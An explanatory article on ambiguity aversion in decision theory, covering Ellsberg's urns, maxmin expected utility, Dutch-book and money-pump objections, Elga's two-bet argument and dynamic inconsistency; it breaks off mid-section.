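# Money-pump and value-of-information objections to ambiguity aversion

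## What is ambiguity aversion, and what is held against it?

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for betting on events with known odds over events with unknown odds. Ambiguity, in this sense, is uncertainty about an event whose probability nobody knows, or for which there is no good evidence. The outcome of an operation that no surgeon has ever tried is ambiguous, whereas the toss of a fair coin is uncertain but has known odds. Many people are ambiguity-averse, and economists have developed formal theories to describe them. These theories depart from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. In that theory, an agent gives each possible state of the world a probability and each outcome a utility (a number for how much the agent wants it), then picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of utility. Critics argue that an agent who departs from the theory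 by being ambiguity-averse ends up worse off, and defenders deny it. The dispute also bears on AI, since one common argument for expecting capable AI agents to maximise expected utility is that any other agent would be open to exploitation.

In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) give a medical example. A patient must choose among three procedures, each of which will either cure her or kill her at once. Doctors have studied the first in depth and put its chance of success at exactly 50%. The other two are new, and nobody knows how likely either is to work, only that exactly one of them would. A patient who prefers the well-studied procedure to each of the new ones is ambiguity-averse. No probabilities can account for her preference, because the chances of the two new procedures must add up to 100%, so at least one of them is as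 likely to work as the procedure she prefers, or more likely.

### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg set out two thought experiments that researchers still use. In the first, two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is either red or black. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each colour, while Urn I may hold anything from 0 to 100 red balls. A person bets on a colour and wins $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. Within either urn, most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on either colour from Urn II than on the same colour from Urn I. If these choices reflected probabilities, red and black would each have a probability below one half in Urn I, which is impossible. Ellsberg reported much the same pattern when people first drew a small sample from Urn I, say one red ball and one black, though this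 makes them a little less reluctant to bet on it.

Ellsberg's second case uses only one urn. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are black and the other 60 are red or yellow in unknown proportion. (Ellsberg made red the colour with the known count. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, a critique of theories of ambiguity aversion, made it black and named the four bets f1 to f4.) Each bet is an act, meaning an option described by its payoff in each possible state of the world. The payoffs are in units of utility.

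| Act | Black | Red | Yellow | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | a bet on black |
| f2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | a bet on red |
| f3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | a bet against red |
| f4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | a bet against black |

The usual choices are f1 over f2, and f4 over f3. No single probability assignment P fits both:

- f1 over f2 requires P(black) > P(red).
- f4 over f3 requires P(red) + P(yellow) > P(black) + P(yellow), and so P(red) > P(black).

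An ambiguity-averse person prefers betting on black to betting on red, and also prefers betting against black to betting against red. Both preferences are needed to show ambiguity aversion, because someone with only the first may simply think that red balls are scarce. But if she thinks that, she should prefer betting against red to betting against black. Ordinary risk aversion does not explain the two preferences either, because all four bets offer the same two prizes.

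These choices break an axiom from the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two acts does not depend on states in which they pay the same. Acts f1 and f2 both pay 0 on yellow. Changing both of those payoffs to 10 turns f1 into f3 and f2 into f4, so anyone who prefers f1 to f2 should prefer f3 to f4. In 1954 Savage proved that an agent whose choices obey this axiom and a few others acts as if it had one probability distribution and maximised expected utility.

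The principle is intuitively appealing. If the ball is yellow, the choice between f3 and f4 makes no difference, and if it is not yellow, that choice is the same as the one between f1 and f2. But an ambiguity-averse person can reply that adding the same prize on yellow to both acts affects their ambiguity differently. Red and yellow together make exactly 60 balls, so the added prize turns the bet on red, whose odds are unknown, into a bet with exactly a two-thirds chance of winning. It turns the bet on black, whose odds are known, into one with a chance anywhere from one third to certainty.

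Ellsberg tested his urn problems on some leading decision theorists. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms, or said that they would. Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully, while Howard Raiffa was inclined to violate them but felt guilty about it. Savage himself, when Ellsberg last tested him, still wanted to violate the principle after thinking the matter over. The preference also does more than break ties, since many people still favoured the urn with known odds when Ellsberg lowered those odds from even to 49 to 51.

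Formal experiments have mostly supported Ellsberg. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013), a survey, lists studies that found the same overall tendency in students, business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives. In one of these studies, MacCrimmon and Larsson varied the share of balls of the known colour from 20% to 50%, and violations were most frequent at 33%, roughly the share Ellsberg used. But people often seek ambiguity when the known chance of a good result is small, apparently because the unknown chance might be larger. The aversion also shrinks considerably, though it doesn't vanish, when experimenters ask people to price each bet separately instead of comparing the bets directly.

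### How to value a bet with unknown odds

An agent that cannot settle on one distribution might take several seriously. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave this idea its best-known form. The agent has a set of priors C, a collection of probability distributions in place of a single one. It values an act by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives:

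V(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s, and u(f(s)) is the utility of what f pays in s. The agent then picks the act with the highest V. This is maxmin expected utility, or MEU.

For the urn, suppose every prior in C gives black a probability of 1/3, red can have any probability r from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the rest. The expected payoff of f1 is 10/3 under every prior, and that of f4 is 20/3, so V(f1) = 10/3 and V(f4) = 20/3. The expected payoff of f2 is 10r, which is lowest at r = 0, so V(f2) = 0. The expected payoff of f3 is 10(1 − r), which is lowest at r = 2/3, so V(f3) = 10/3. The agent therefore makes both of Ellsberg's choices, f1 over f2 and f4 over f3. It judges f2 as if the urn held no red balls and f3 as if it held no yellow ones. Because the distribution used to value a bet changes with the bet, no single distribution can reproduce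 the ranking.

These values are extreme. Act f3 pays everything that f1 pays and 10 more on yellow, yet the two acts get the same value. Machina and Siniscalchi note that a narrower set of priors yields the same choices, as long as the probability of red ranges from below 1/3 to above it. Ellsberg's own 1961 rule was milder in the same way. It takes a weighted average of an act's expected payoff under the agent's best estimate and its worst expected payoff over the reasonable distributions. The first has weight p, which represents the agent's confidence in the estimate, and the second has weight 1 − p. With a best estimate of 1/3 for each colour, the rules compare as follows.

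| Act | MEU, red from 0 to 2/3 | Ellsberg's rule, p = 1/4 | Ellsberg's rule, p = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| f2 | 0 | 0.83 | 2.50 |
| f3 | 3.33 | 4.17 | 5.83 |
| f4 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

As confidence grows, the gaps between f1 and f2 and between f4 and f3 close, and at p = 1 the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Ellsberg distinguished this attitude from pessimism. The person he had in mind acts as though the worst outcome were somewhat more likely than her best estimate implies, but she does not expect it to happen.

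MEU agents also like to hedge. A bet on red alone and a bet on yellow alone are each worth 0 to the agent with the widest set of priors, but a fair coin toss between the two is worth 10/3, because the unknown proportion cancels out. Hedging also matters to an early objection by Raiffa, described by Machina and Siniscalchi. Suppose a fair coin decides between f1 and f4. Exactly one of the two pays whatever colour is drawn, so the chance of winning is one half. The same holds for a toss between f2 and f3. Yet Raiffa argued that someone who prefers f1 to f2 and f4 to f3 should prefer the first toss to the second. An MEU agent that judges the coin and the ball together rejects this step and values both tosses at 5, because mixing f2 with f3 removes the ambiguity that made them unattractive. Raiffa's argument therefore persuades only those who already accept that preferences must survive mixing,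 which is close to the point at issue. However, the hedge lasts only until the coin lands, which is a first sign that timing could cause problems for MEU agents.

MEU has several rivals:

- Choquet expected utility replaces probabilities with weights that need not add up, so that red and yellow can each weigh less separately than half of what they weigh together.
- The smooth model puts probabilities on the possible make-ups of the urn, works out an act's expected utility under each, and averages the results after passing them through a curve that penalises spread.
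- Variational preferences take the minimum over all distributions, as MEU does over its set, but add a cost to each distribution that is larger the less plausible the distribution is.
- Truman Bewley's incomplete-preference model keeps a set of priors, and ranks one act above another only if it has the higher expected utility under every prior in the set.

Like MEU, the Choquet, smooth and variational models give complete preferences, because each assigns every act a single number and any two numbers can be compared. Bewley's model assigns no such number. In the urn, f1 is better than f2 under the priors that make red rarer than black and worse under those that make red more common, so the agent neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. The same is true of f3 and f4. Bewley added that an agent in this position keeps what it already has unless some alternative is better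 under every prior. An argument that exploits gaps in an agent's preferences doesn't apply to an agent whose preferences are complete. Elga and Gustafsson direct their argument at agents with complete preferences, and Gustafsson deals with the others in separate work.

### Choosing in stages

So far the agent has made one choice without learning anything first. The objections arise when it chooses, learns something, and perhaps chooses again, so it needs a rule for revising its set of priors. The simplest rule is prior-by-prior updating, which applies Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability on new evidence) to every distribution in the set. Suppose the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. The probability of black, which was exactly 1/3 under every prior, becomes 1 under the prior with no red balls, 1/2 under the prior with 30, and stays at 1/3 under the prior with 60. It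 now ranges from 1/3 to 1, which can change how the agent ranks the bets.

An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it preferred at the start is still the one it prefers when the time comes to carry it out. Consequentialism, which is unrelated here to the ethical theory of that name, is the condition that an agent's current choice does not depend on its past choices or on payoffs in states already ruled out. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this condition fact-based updating, and Elga and Gustafsson call it Learning Elimination.

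Agents whose preferences will change can handle the change in different ways. For example, a smoker might decide on Monday not to smoke at a party on Friday, even though she will want to by then.

- If she is naive, she ignores the coming change: she takes her cigarettes along, fully expecting to leave them alone, and smokes.
- If she is sophisticated, she predicts the change and plans around it, for instance by throwing the packet away on Monday.
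- If she is resolute, she takes the packet, wants a cigarette when Friday comes, and does not smoke, because that was her plan.

Resolute choice looks like the best of the three, since the agent keeps both her options and her plan. But it requires her to act against what she prefers at the time, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can do that.

A money pump is a sequence of choices in which an agent gives up, for no gain, something it could have kept for free. In the textbook example, an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a penny for each swap until it holds what it started with and is three pennies poorer. The value of information is the most an agent would pay to learn something before choosing. For an agent that gives each colour a probability of 1/3 and must pick f1 or f2, learning first whether the ball is black raises the expected payoff from 10/3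 to 20/3, so the information is worth 10/3. The value is negative if the agent would pay not to learn.

### The two objections

The money-pump objection is that an ambiguity-averse agent can be led to give up something for nothing through a series of choices that each seem right to it at the time. The value-of-information objection is that such an agent will sometimes pay to avoid free and relevant evidence.

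Ellsberg foresaw a complaint of the first kind and rejected it. He wrote in 1961 that ambiguity-averse behaviour does not amount to "throwing away utility", as it would if it led people to choose strongly dominated strategies. (A strongly dominated strategy is worse than some other available strategy in every state.) He saw no obvious reason why ambiguity-averse people would do worse in the long run than if they changed their preferences to fit Savage's axioms.

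Ellsberg was right about single choices, at least for MEU. If one act pays more than another in every state of the urn, its expected utility is higher under every prior, so its lowest expected utility is also higher and the agent never picks the dominated act. But Ellsberg argued from single choices, and his critics ask about sequences. Elga and Gustafsson answer him by name and conclude that ambiguity-averse agents do throw away utility, under very general conditions. On Ellsberg's side, the LessWrong post *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* presents an ambiguity-averse way of betting and claims that nobody can pump it.

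## Can bets and contracts alone exploit an ambiguity-averse agent?

The simplest way to exploit a bettor is a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together lose money in every state. It requires no new information or change of preference. The classical argument assumes that an agent has a fair price for every bet, a single price at which it would buy or sell the bet. If these prices break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can combine bets at those prices into a contract that loses the agent money in every state.

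An MEU agent doesn't have a fair price for an ambiguous bet, so the argument may not apply to one who makes Ellsberg's choices, even though those choices fit no probability distribution.

### Why no set of bets loses for certain

Let X be a bet, with payoffs in utility, and let C be the agent's set of priors. If the agent holds nothing else and buys X at price b, the lowest expected payoff of its position is the lowest expected payoff of X, minus b. It is therefore willing to pay up to

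min over P in C of E_P[X].

If it sells X at price s, it receives s and owes X, so the worst case is now the prior under which X is worth most. It will not sell for less than

max over P in C of E_P[X].

For a single event, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* calls the corresponding numbers the lower and upper envelope. The buying price is never above the selling price, and the two are equal only if every prior gives the bet the same expected value. With the widest set of priors for Ellsberg's urn, a bet that pays 10 on red has a buying price of 0 and a selling price of 6.67. A bet that pays 10 if the ball is not black has a buying and selling price of 6.67, because the odds of black are known.

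This gap protects the agent. Suppose that it accepts several bets, each with an expected payoff of at least 0 under every prior in its set. Under any one prior, the expected payoff of the package is the sum of the bets' expected payoffs, so it is also at least 0. A package that lost in every state would have a negative expected payoff under every prior, so the agent cannot have accepted one. The statistician Peter Walley called this condition avoiding sure loss. It also holds if the agent accepts a bet only if adding it does not lower the worst-case value of the agent's total holdings. The proof assumes that the set of priors stays the same from the first bet to the last.

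*The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, the 2012 LessWrong post, relies on the same gap but uses a much narrower set of priors. In the colours used here, black has a probability of exactly 1/3, while red has either 4/9 or 2/9 and yellow has the other. The author's reply to a commenter gives the resulting prices for bets that pay $9 and an agent that values money in proportion to its amount.

| Event that pays $9 | Buys at | Sells at |
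|---|---|---|
| Black | $3 | $3 |
| Red | $2 | $4 |
| Yellow | $2 | $4 |
| Black or red | $5 | $7 |
| Red or yellow | $6 | $6 |

The commenter's attempted Dutch book would lose the commenter $2 at these prices. The plan was to sell the agent separate bets on black and on red, and buy back a bet on black-or-red for less than the agent had paid for the two. The payoffs would cancel, so the agent would lose the difference. But the agent pays $3 and $2 for the separate bets and asks $7 for the combined one.

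The post compares the bets to boots. A bet on black is like a pair of boots, a bet on red like two left boots, and a bet on yellow like two right boots. Nobody pays half the price of a pair for one boot, and nobody thinks this makes boot owners exploitable. The comparison also explains why prices depend on what the agent already holds. Someone with a spare left boot will pay extra for a right one. Similarly, an agent that already has the bet on red will pay up to $4 for the bet on yellow, because the two bets together have known odds.

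### What the agent passes up

Commenters on the post raised better objections than the failed Dutch book. One proposed offering the agent three single-colour bets, at $2.50 for red, $2.50 for yellow and $3.01 for black. Together they cost $8.01 and pay $9 for certain, yet the agent would turn down each one if it were offered alone. The author replied that the agent would take red and yellow together for $5. It turns down the bet on red only if it doesn't know that the bet on yellow is coming, and in that case nobody has offered it a sure gain, so the refusal is not obviously foolish.

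Another commenter imagined two agents, one with a bet that has an even chance of winning and one with a bet whose chance lies between 1/4 and 3/4. A government offers each of them 0.1 to swap. Two expected-utility maximisers who put both chances at one half would swap and take the subsidy. Two ambiguity-averse agents would not, because the owner of the even bet would go from a worst case of 0.5 to one of 0.35, including the subsidy. The author answered with a case that keeps the ambiguous bet but replaces the even bet with one that has a known chance of 1/4. In this case the ambiguity-averse agents swap and the expected-utility maximisers refuse, so either side can object that the other passes up the subsidy.

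That reply shows that a refused subsidy is not in itself evidence of a mistake, but it leaves part of the objection unanswered. In the original case, the swap leaves the two agents with the same two bets between them, plus 0.2. If a fair coin were going to decide who got which bet, both agents would want to agree beforehand to swap, but they refuse once they know which bet is theirs.

A third complaint is that ambiguity-averse agents do badly in business. An agent that buys at $2 and sells at $4 can't compete with a dealer who quotes $3 for both, and the dealer can also profit from such agents directly. Suppose one agent holds only a $9 bet on red and another holds only a $9 bet on yellow. Each values its bet at $2 and would accept $2.01 for it. A dealer who buys both owns a bet on red-or-yellow, which any of these agents will buy for $6, and so makes $1.98 without risk. Neither seller has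 lost anything by its own valuation, and insurance companies profit from risk-averse people in much the same way. Still, if the sellers had found each other first, they could have combined their bets and made that money themselves.

The most general comment was that immunity to money pumps shows only that the agent is consistent, and that an agent can be consistently wrong. The author accepted that money-pump arguments cannot prove everything Bayesians believe. With this set of priors, the agent keeps preferring the bet on black until the number of black balls falls to 20, against 60 that are red or yellow. Someone who thinks red and yellow equally likely would switch at 30, and would regard every choice of black between those points as a waste of money. But this objection assumes that red and yellow are known to be equally likely, which the ambiguity-averse agent denies.

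### Elga's two bets

The boot owner can say he didn't know the second boot was coming, but Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, removes that excuse. He argues not only against ambiguity aversion but for the broader claim that a perfectly rational agent always has a precise probability for everything. The opposing view is that some evidence is too thin to support a precise probability. For example, suppose a stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object is toothpaste seems arbitrary, and many philosophers would give a range instead.

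Let H be a claim like this one, with a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. The agent cares only about money and values every dollar equally. It knows in advance that it will be offered two bets, one straight after the other, and that it will learn nothing about H in between. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false.

| Position | If H | If not H | Lowest expected payoff |
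|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | −10 | 15 | −5 (at P(H) = 0.8) |
| B alone | 15 | −10 | −7.5 (at P(H) = 0.1) |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with a precise probability p for H never refuses both bets. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive when p is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive when p is above 0.4, so at least one bet is attractive at every p. Now suppose an agent's probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8, and it judges each bet in isolation by its lowest expected value over that range. It refuses A and then B, and ends up with nothing, although taking both would have guaranteed it $5.

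This is a weaker charge than a Dutch book, because the agent loses nothing that it had. It is still serious, because the agent knew about both offers and could see that refusing both is worse than accepting both, whether or not H is true. Elga thinks it obvious that no perfectly rational agent would do this, and admits that he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees. Some do, including the philosopher Isaac Levi, who accepted that his own decision rule allows both refusals.

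In 2010 Elga listed Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule among those that allow an agent to refuse both bets. Two years later Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, withdrew this, crediting the statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld as well as a defence of the maxmin rule by Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*. The mistake was to value each bet as if the other did not exist. An MEU agent that foresees both offers and counts its holdings reasons backwards from bet B:

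- If it has taken A, then taking B as well gives 5 for certain, and refusing B leaves it with A alone, worth −5 in the worst case. It will take B.
- If it has refused A, then taking B is worth −7.5 in the worst case, and refusing it gives 0. It will refuse B.
- So when A comes up, the real choice is between both bets and neither, and it takes both.

Elga had also argued that an agent who cares only about money should not treat bet B differently because of what it did with bet A. In his example, Sally has refused A and now faces B in one situation, and only ever faces B in another. Her choice about B has the same monetary consequences in both situations, so he concluded that the same choices must be rational in both. He used this argument against two possible repairs. One requires an agent that refuses A to plan to accept B and stick to the plan. The other counts the pair of refusals as irrational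 even though neither refusal is irrational separately. Elga also rejected the idea that refusing A should make the agent more confident in H, which he compared to becoming surer of rain because one has put on a poncho.

MEU passes Sally's test. The agent refuses B whether it has refused A or was never offered A. It accepts B only when it already holds A, and then the money at stake is different, because B turns a gamble into a sure $5. Mahtani (2016) makes this point in defence of the maxmin rule in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, but she ultimately rejects the reply to Elga that depends on it.

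### Which rules still allow both refusals

Whether foresight helps depends on the agent's decision rule. Chandler proved in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that an MEU agent always takes at least one of the two bets, whatever its range of probabilities for H. This holds if the agent knows its own priors, remembers what it chose, and is certain that it will still have the same opinion of H and still choose rationally when bet B arrives. If its lowest probability of H is above 0.4, it will take B even if it has refused A. If that probability is 0.4 or less, refusing A is worth at most 0 in the worst case, whereas taking A is worth at least 5, because the agent can then take B as well.

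Chandler also showed that several popular rules fail even under these conditions. One is E-admissibility, which permits an act if at least one prior in the set ranks it highest. At the second offer, this rule permits either answer, so the agent can't predict what it will do. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to accept or refuse B. Under the prior that gives H a probability of 0.8, refusing A has an expected payoff of 5 and taking it has one of 0, so refusing A is permissible. Refusing B is then permissible too, under the prior that gives H a probability of 0.1. The agent may therefore refuse both bets, even though no single prior supports both refusals. Two looser rules, maximality and interval dominance, also permit this. Maximality rules out an act only if the same alternative is better under every prior, and interval dominance rules it out only if its highest expected payoff is below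 the lowest expected payoff of another act.

Chandler left open what happens under maximax, which picks the act with the highest best-case expected payoff, but the answer can be calculated for this case. The agent foresees that it would keep A alone if it took A (12.5 against 5), and that it would take B if it refused A (10 against 0). It therefore takes A alone and never refuses both.

Bewley's agent, which keeps what it has unless a change is better under every prior, does worst. If it held A, it would not add B, because adding B is an improvement only if the probability of H is above 0.4. If it held nothing, it would not take B either. It therefore foresees that taking A would leave it with A alone, and because A alone is not better than nothing under every prior, it refuses both bets.

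| Rule | If it has taken A | If it has refused A | Outcome with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEU | takes B | refuses B | takes both |
| Maximax | refuses B | takes B | takes A alone |
| E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance | either | either | may refuse both |
| Bewley, keeping what it has | refuses B | refuses B | refuses both |

If these agents could decide on both offers at once, none of them would refuse both, because a sure $5 is better than nothing under every prior. Bradley's *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories* presents this one-shot version separately from the sequential one.

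Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, defend imprecise agents more broadly, arguing that Elga assumes too much about rationality. They reject the requirement that an agent's sequence of choices should never turn out worse than another sequence it could have chosen. They argue that an agent can only make the best decision available now, and that a judgement on the whole sequence comes too late to guide it. This is fair if the second offer surprises the agent, but much less convincing if the agent knew about both offers from the start, as Elga's does. Their other reply, that the choice about B may reasonably depend on what happened with A, is the one that works for MEU.

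Mahtani objects to reasoning backwards at all. She asks how someone with no precise opinion on whether it will rain in London at midday on a distant New Year's Day would actually bet. He would gladly pay one cent for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and would refuse to pay 99 cents. At 45 cents he would waver and then decide on a whim. If so, he can't predict what he will do about bet B, so he can't reason backwards from that choice. She thinks that either the maxmin rule literally describes the agent, in which case his opinions were never unsettled in the way that motivated the theory, or it doesn't, and he may refuse both bets.

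This is a good objection to MEU as an account of people with vague opinions, but it has less force against ambiguity aversion as such. An ambiguity-averse agent may have a definite set of priors and a settled preference for known odds, in which case it can predict its own choices as well as an expected-utility maximiser can.

But if the expected-utility maximiser's probability for H is 0.5, it accepts each bet on its own merits and gets the $5 without having heard of B in advance. An MEU agent gets the $5 only if it knows, when offered A, that B will follow. In ordinary life people usually don't know which offers are coming, so an MEU agent will pass up combinations worth having. How much it loses depends on how often matching offers arrive separately. It loses nothing if it treats a lifetime of bets as a single policy and knows which bets to expect.

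### Sellers who make the terms ambiguous

So far the counterparty has offered bets on something nobody controls. A seller can also make the terms of the deal ambiguous. Bose and Renou (2014), in *Mechanism Design with Ambiguous Communication Devices*, showed that a designer who deliberately makes communication between people ambiguous can achieve outcomes that they would have no incentive to go along with under any unambiguous scheme. Di Tillio, Kos and Messner (2017), in *The Design of Ambiguous Mechanisms*, found that someone selling an object to an ambiguity-averse buyer can raise his profit by committing to a set of terms and hiding some of them.

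For example, suppose a seller has plenty of copies of a product that costs him nothing. Of six buyers, three value it at 4, two at 6 and one at 18, but he can't tell them apart. With a single price, he can earn at most 24, by charging 4. Instead, he seals one of two rules in an envelope and then asks each buyer to state her value.

| Stated value | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | gets it for 18 | gets it for 18 |
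| 6 | gets nothing, pays nothing | gets it for 6 |
| 4 | gets it for 4 | gets nothing, pays nothing |

If the buyer who values the product at 18 claims a value of 4, she gains 14 under rule 1 and nothing under rule 2, so an MEU buyer counts the lie as worth 0. Claiming 6 is also worth 0 to her, because she gains only under rule 2. Telling the truth is worth 0 as well, so she pays 18 if buyers tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying. The buyers who value the product at 6 have no reason to lie either. The seller earns 30 under both rules, so the buyers can't infer from his interests which one he sealed. An expected-utility maximiser who valued the product at 18 and thought the two rules equally likely would claim 4 and expect to gain 7, and the scheme would fail.

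Nobody in this example pays more than the product is worth to her, so the example is not a Dutch book. But the buyers gain nothing under the sealed rules, while at a price of 4 they would have gained 18 in total.

However, the seller's extra profit depends on buyers not hedging, as well as on their treating both rules as possible. The buyer who values the product at 18 could toss a fair coin to decide whether to claim 4 or 6. Her expected gain would then be 7 under rule 1 and 6 under rule 2. An MEU buyer who judges the coin and the envelope together would therefore lie, because her expected gain is at least 6 under either rule.

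Persuaders can use ambiguity too. In *Ambiguous Persuasion* (Beauchêne, Li and Li 2019), a sender chooses a test, and a receiver sees the result and then acts. The sender may leave it ambiguous which of several tests produced the result. If both follow MEU and the receiver updates prior by prior, the sender can sometimes do better than with any single known test. Xiaoyu Cheng later let the receiver choose in advance what to do after each possible message, and found that an MEU sender then gains nothing from ambiguity. In further work with Klibanoff, Mukerji and Renou, Cheng found that the gain can return if the sender is neutral towards ambiguity or not too averse to it, but never if the receiver has only two actions. So an ambiguity-averse receiver is not always open to manipulation, and in the MEU case manipulation works because she acts differently after the message than she would have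 planned.

### Do ambiguity-averse investors keep their wealth?

Market-selection models predict which investors keep any wealth in the long run. Scott Condie (2008), in *Living with Ambiguity*, put MEU investors in a market with expected-utility maximisers who have correct beliefs. The MEU investors can keep a share of the wealth if the economy as a whole carries no risk, but they generally lose it if the economy does carry risk.

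A simple case shows why. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and total output is 1.1 in a good year and 0.9 in a bad one. All investors have logarithmic utility, save the same share of their wealth, and can trade claims on either kind of year. Expected-utility maximisers with correct beliefs own almost everything, so they set the prices. Because output is lower in bad years, a claim to $1 in a bad year costs 55 cents and a claim to $1 in a good year costs 45 cents.

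An investor who was sure the odds were even would buy more of the cheaper claim. An MEU investor whose probability for a good year ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 does not, because the probability of a good year might be below 0.45. She buys equal amounts of both claims and bears no risk. Her wealth relative to everyone else's falls by 10% in a good year and rises by 10% in a bad one. One year of each leaves her with 99% of her initial share, and 100 years of each leave her with about 37%. If output were the same every year, both claims would cost 50 cents, everybody would hold the safe portfolio, and her share would never change.

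This investor falls behind those who bear the risk because she gives up the reward for bearing it, not because anyone has tricked her. Her decline is also slow compared with that of people whose beliefs are precise but wrong. Over the same two years, an expected-utility maximiser who is convinced that good years have a probability of only 0.3 keeps 84% of his share, while she keeps 99% of hers. Nobody knows the odds of an ambiguous event, so it is a strong assumption that her competitors have them right.

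The result also depends on how ambiguity aversion affects saving. Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2015), in *Survival with Ambiguity*, examined investors who follow the smooth model instead of MEU. Some of these investors save more because of ambiguity, and the extra saving can keep them in the market even alongside expected-utility maximisers with correct beliefs.

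## How does learning something set the agent against its own plan?

The proof that no package of bets can cost an MEU agent money for certain holds only while the agent's set of priors stays the same. Relevant news changes the set, and a bet the agent planned to take can then look bad.

### The urn as a decision tree

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow. Suppose someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets 10 and has nothing to decide. If it isn't, the agent chooses between a bet on black (u) and a bet on red (d), each of which pays 10 or nothing. The agent knows this setup in advance.

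Before the draw, the agent can compare two plans. Choosing u after "not yellow" pays 10 if the ball is black or yellow, so this plan is equivalent to act f3. Choosing d instead pays 10 if the ball is red or yellow, which is equivalent to act f4. With the widest set of priors, f4 is worth 20/3 and f3 is worth 10/3, so the agent plans to choose d.

Now suppose the ball is not yellow, and the agent updates prior by prior. If a prior gave red a probability of r, Bayes' rule turns the probability of black into

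(1/3) / (1/3 + r),

which ranges from 1/3 to 1. The lowest expected payoff of u is therefore 10/3. The lowest expected payoff of d is 0, because the urn may have held no red balls. The agent drops its plan and bets on black.

The agent switches because the news takes away the payoff on yellow. Surprise can't explain the switch, since the agent foresaw this news and had planned for it. At the start, the yellow payoff made up for any shortage of red balls, because every ball missing from the red ones had to be yellow. Under the prior with no red balls, plan d was worth 20/3, all of it from yellow. After the news, d is worth nothing under that prior.

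By its original valuation, the agent has swapped a plan worth 20/3 for one worth 10/3. It has not yet suffered a sure loss, because f3 pays more than f4 if the ball is black.

A narrower set of priors makes the switch smaller but doesn't prevent it. The table gives the agent's valuations for several ranges of the number of red balls, with yellow balls making up the rest of the 60.

| Red balls | Plan d, before | Plan u, before | d after "not yellow" | u after "not yellow" |
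|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 10 to 50 | 6.67 | 4.44 | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| 20 to 40 | 6.67 | 5.56 | 4.00 | 4.29 |
| exactly 30 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The agent in *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, whose priors put the number of red balls at either 20 or 40, would also abandon its plan here if it updated each prior separately.

### Why a different updating rule doesn't help

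Al-Najjar and Weinstein change one number in the tree to show that the problem is not specific to MEU or to prior-by-prior updating. Suppose the agent gets 0 instead of 10 if the ball is yellow. Choosing u after "not yellow" now amounts to act f1, and choosing d amounts to f2. An agent that makes Ellsberg's choices prefers f1 to f2, so this time it plans to choose u.

Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, the two trees offer it the same choice between 10 on black and 10 on red. If its choice ignores what yellow would have paid, it must choose the same way in both trees, even though it planned to choose d in one and u in the other.

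| Preference after "not yellow" | Yellow pays 10 (planned d) | Yellow pays 0 (planned u) |
|---|---|---|
| u over d | breaks the plan | keeps the plan |
| d over u | keeps the plan | breaks the plan |
| indifferent | no longer prefers the plan | no longer prefers the plan |

This argument needs only Ellsberg's two preferences and a later choice that doesn't depend on the yellow payoff. Because it doesn't rely on priors, minimums or Bayes' rule, it also covers the Choquet, smooth and variational models. It doesn't cover Bewley's agent, who has neither of those preferences and so has no preferred plan to abandon.

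Suppose an agent following the smooth model thinks it equally likely that the urn has no red balls or no yellow ones, and averages the square roots of expected payoffs to penalise spread. When yellow pays 10, f4 is worth 6.67 to this agent and f3 about 6.22, so it plans to choose d. The agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow. This is three times as likely if the urn has no yellow balls, so by Bayes' rule the probability of no yellow balls rises to 3/4. Now u is worth about 4.67 and d is worth 3.75, so the agent switches to u.

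Some MEU agents instead break the plan they make when yellow pays 0. For example, an agent whose priors allow anything from 25 to 50 red balls still makes both of Ellsberg's choices, but after learning "not yellow" it values the bet on red (d) at 4.55 and the bet on black (u) at 3.75. It therefore keeps its plan when yellow pays 10, but when yellow pays 0 it plans to bet on black and then bets on red.

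### The link to the sure-thing principle

This argument involves two conditions on the agent. In the definitions below, E is an event the agent might learn has happened.

- Dynamic consistency: if f and g pay the same in every state outside E, the agent prefers f to g at the start exactly when it prefers f to g after learning E.
- Consequentialism: if f′ pays the same as f in every state in E, and g′ pays the same as g, then after learning E the agent ranks f′ against g′ just as it ranks f against g.

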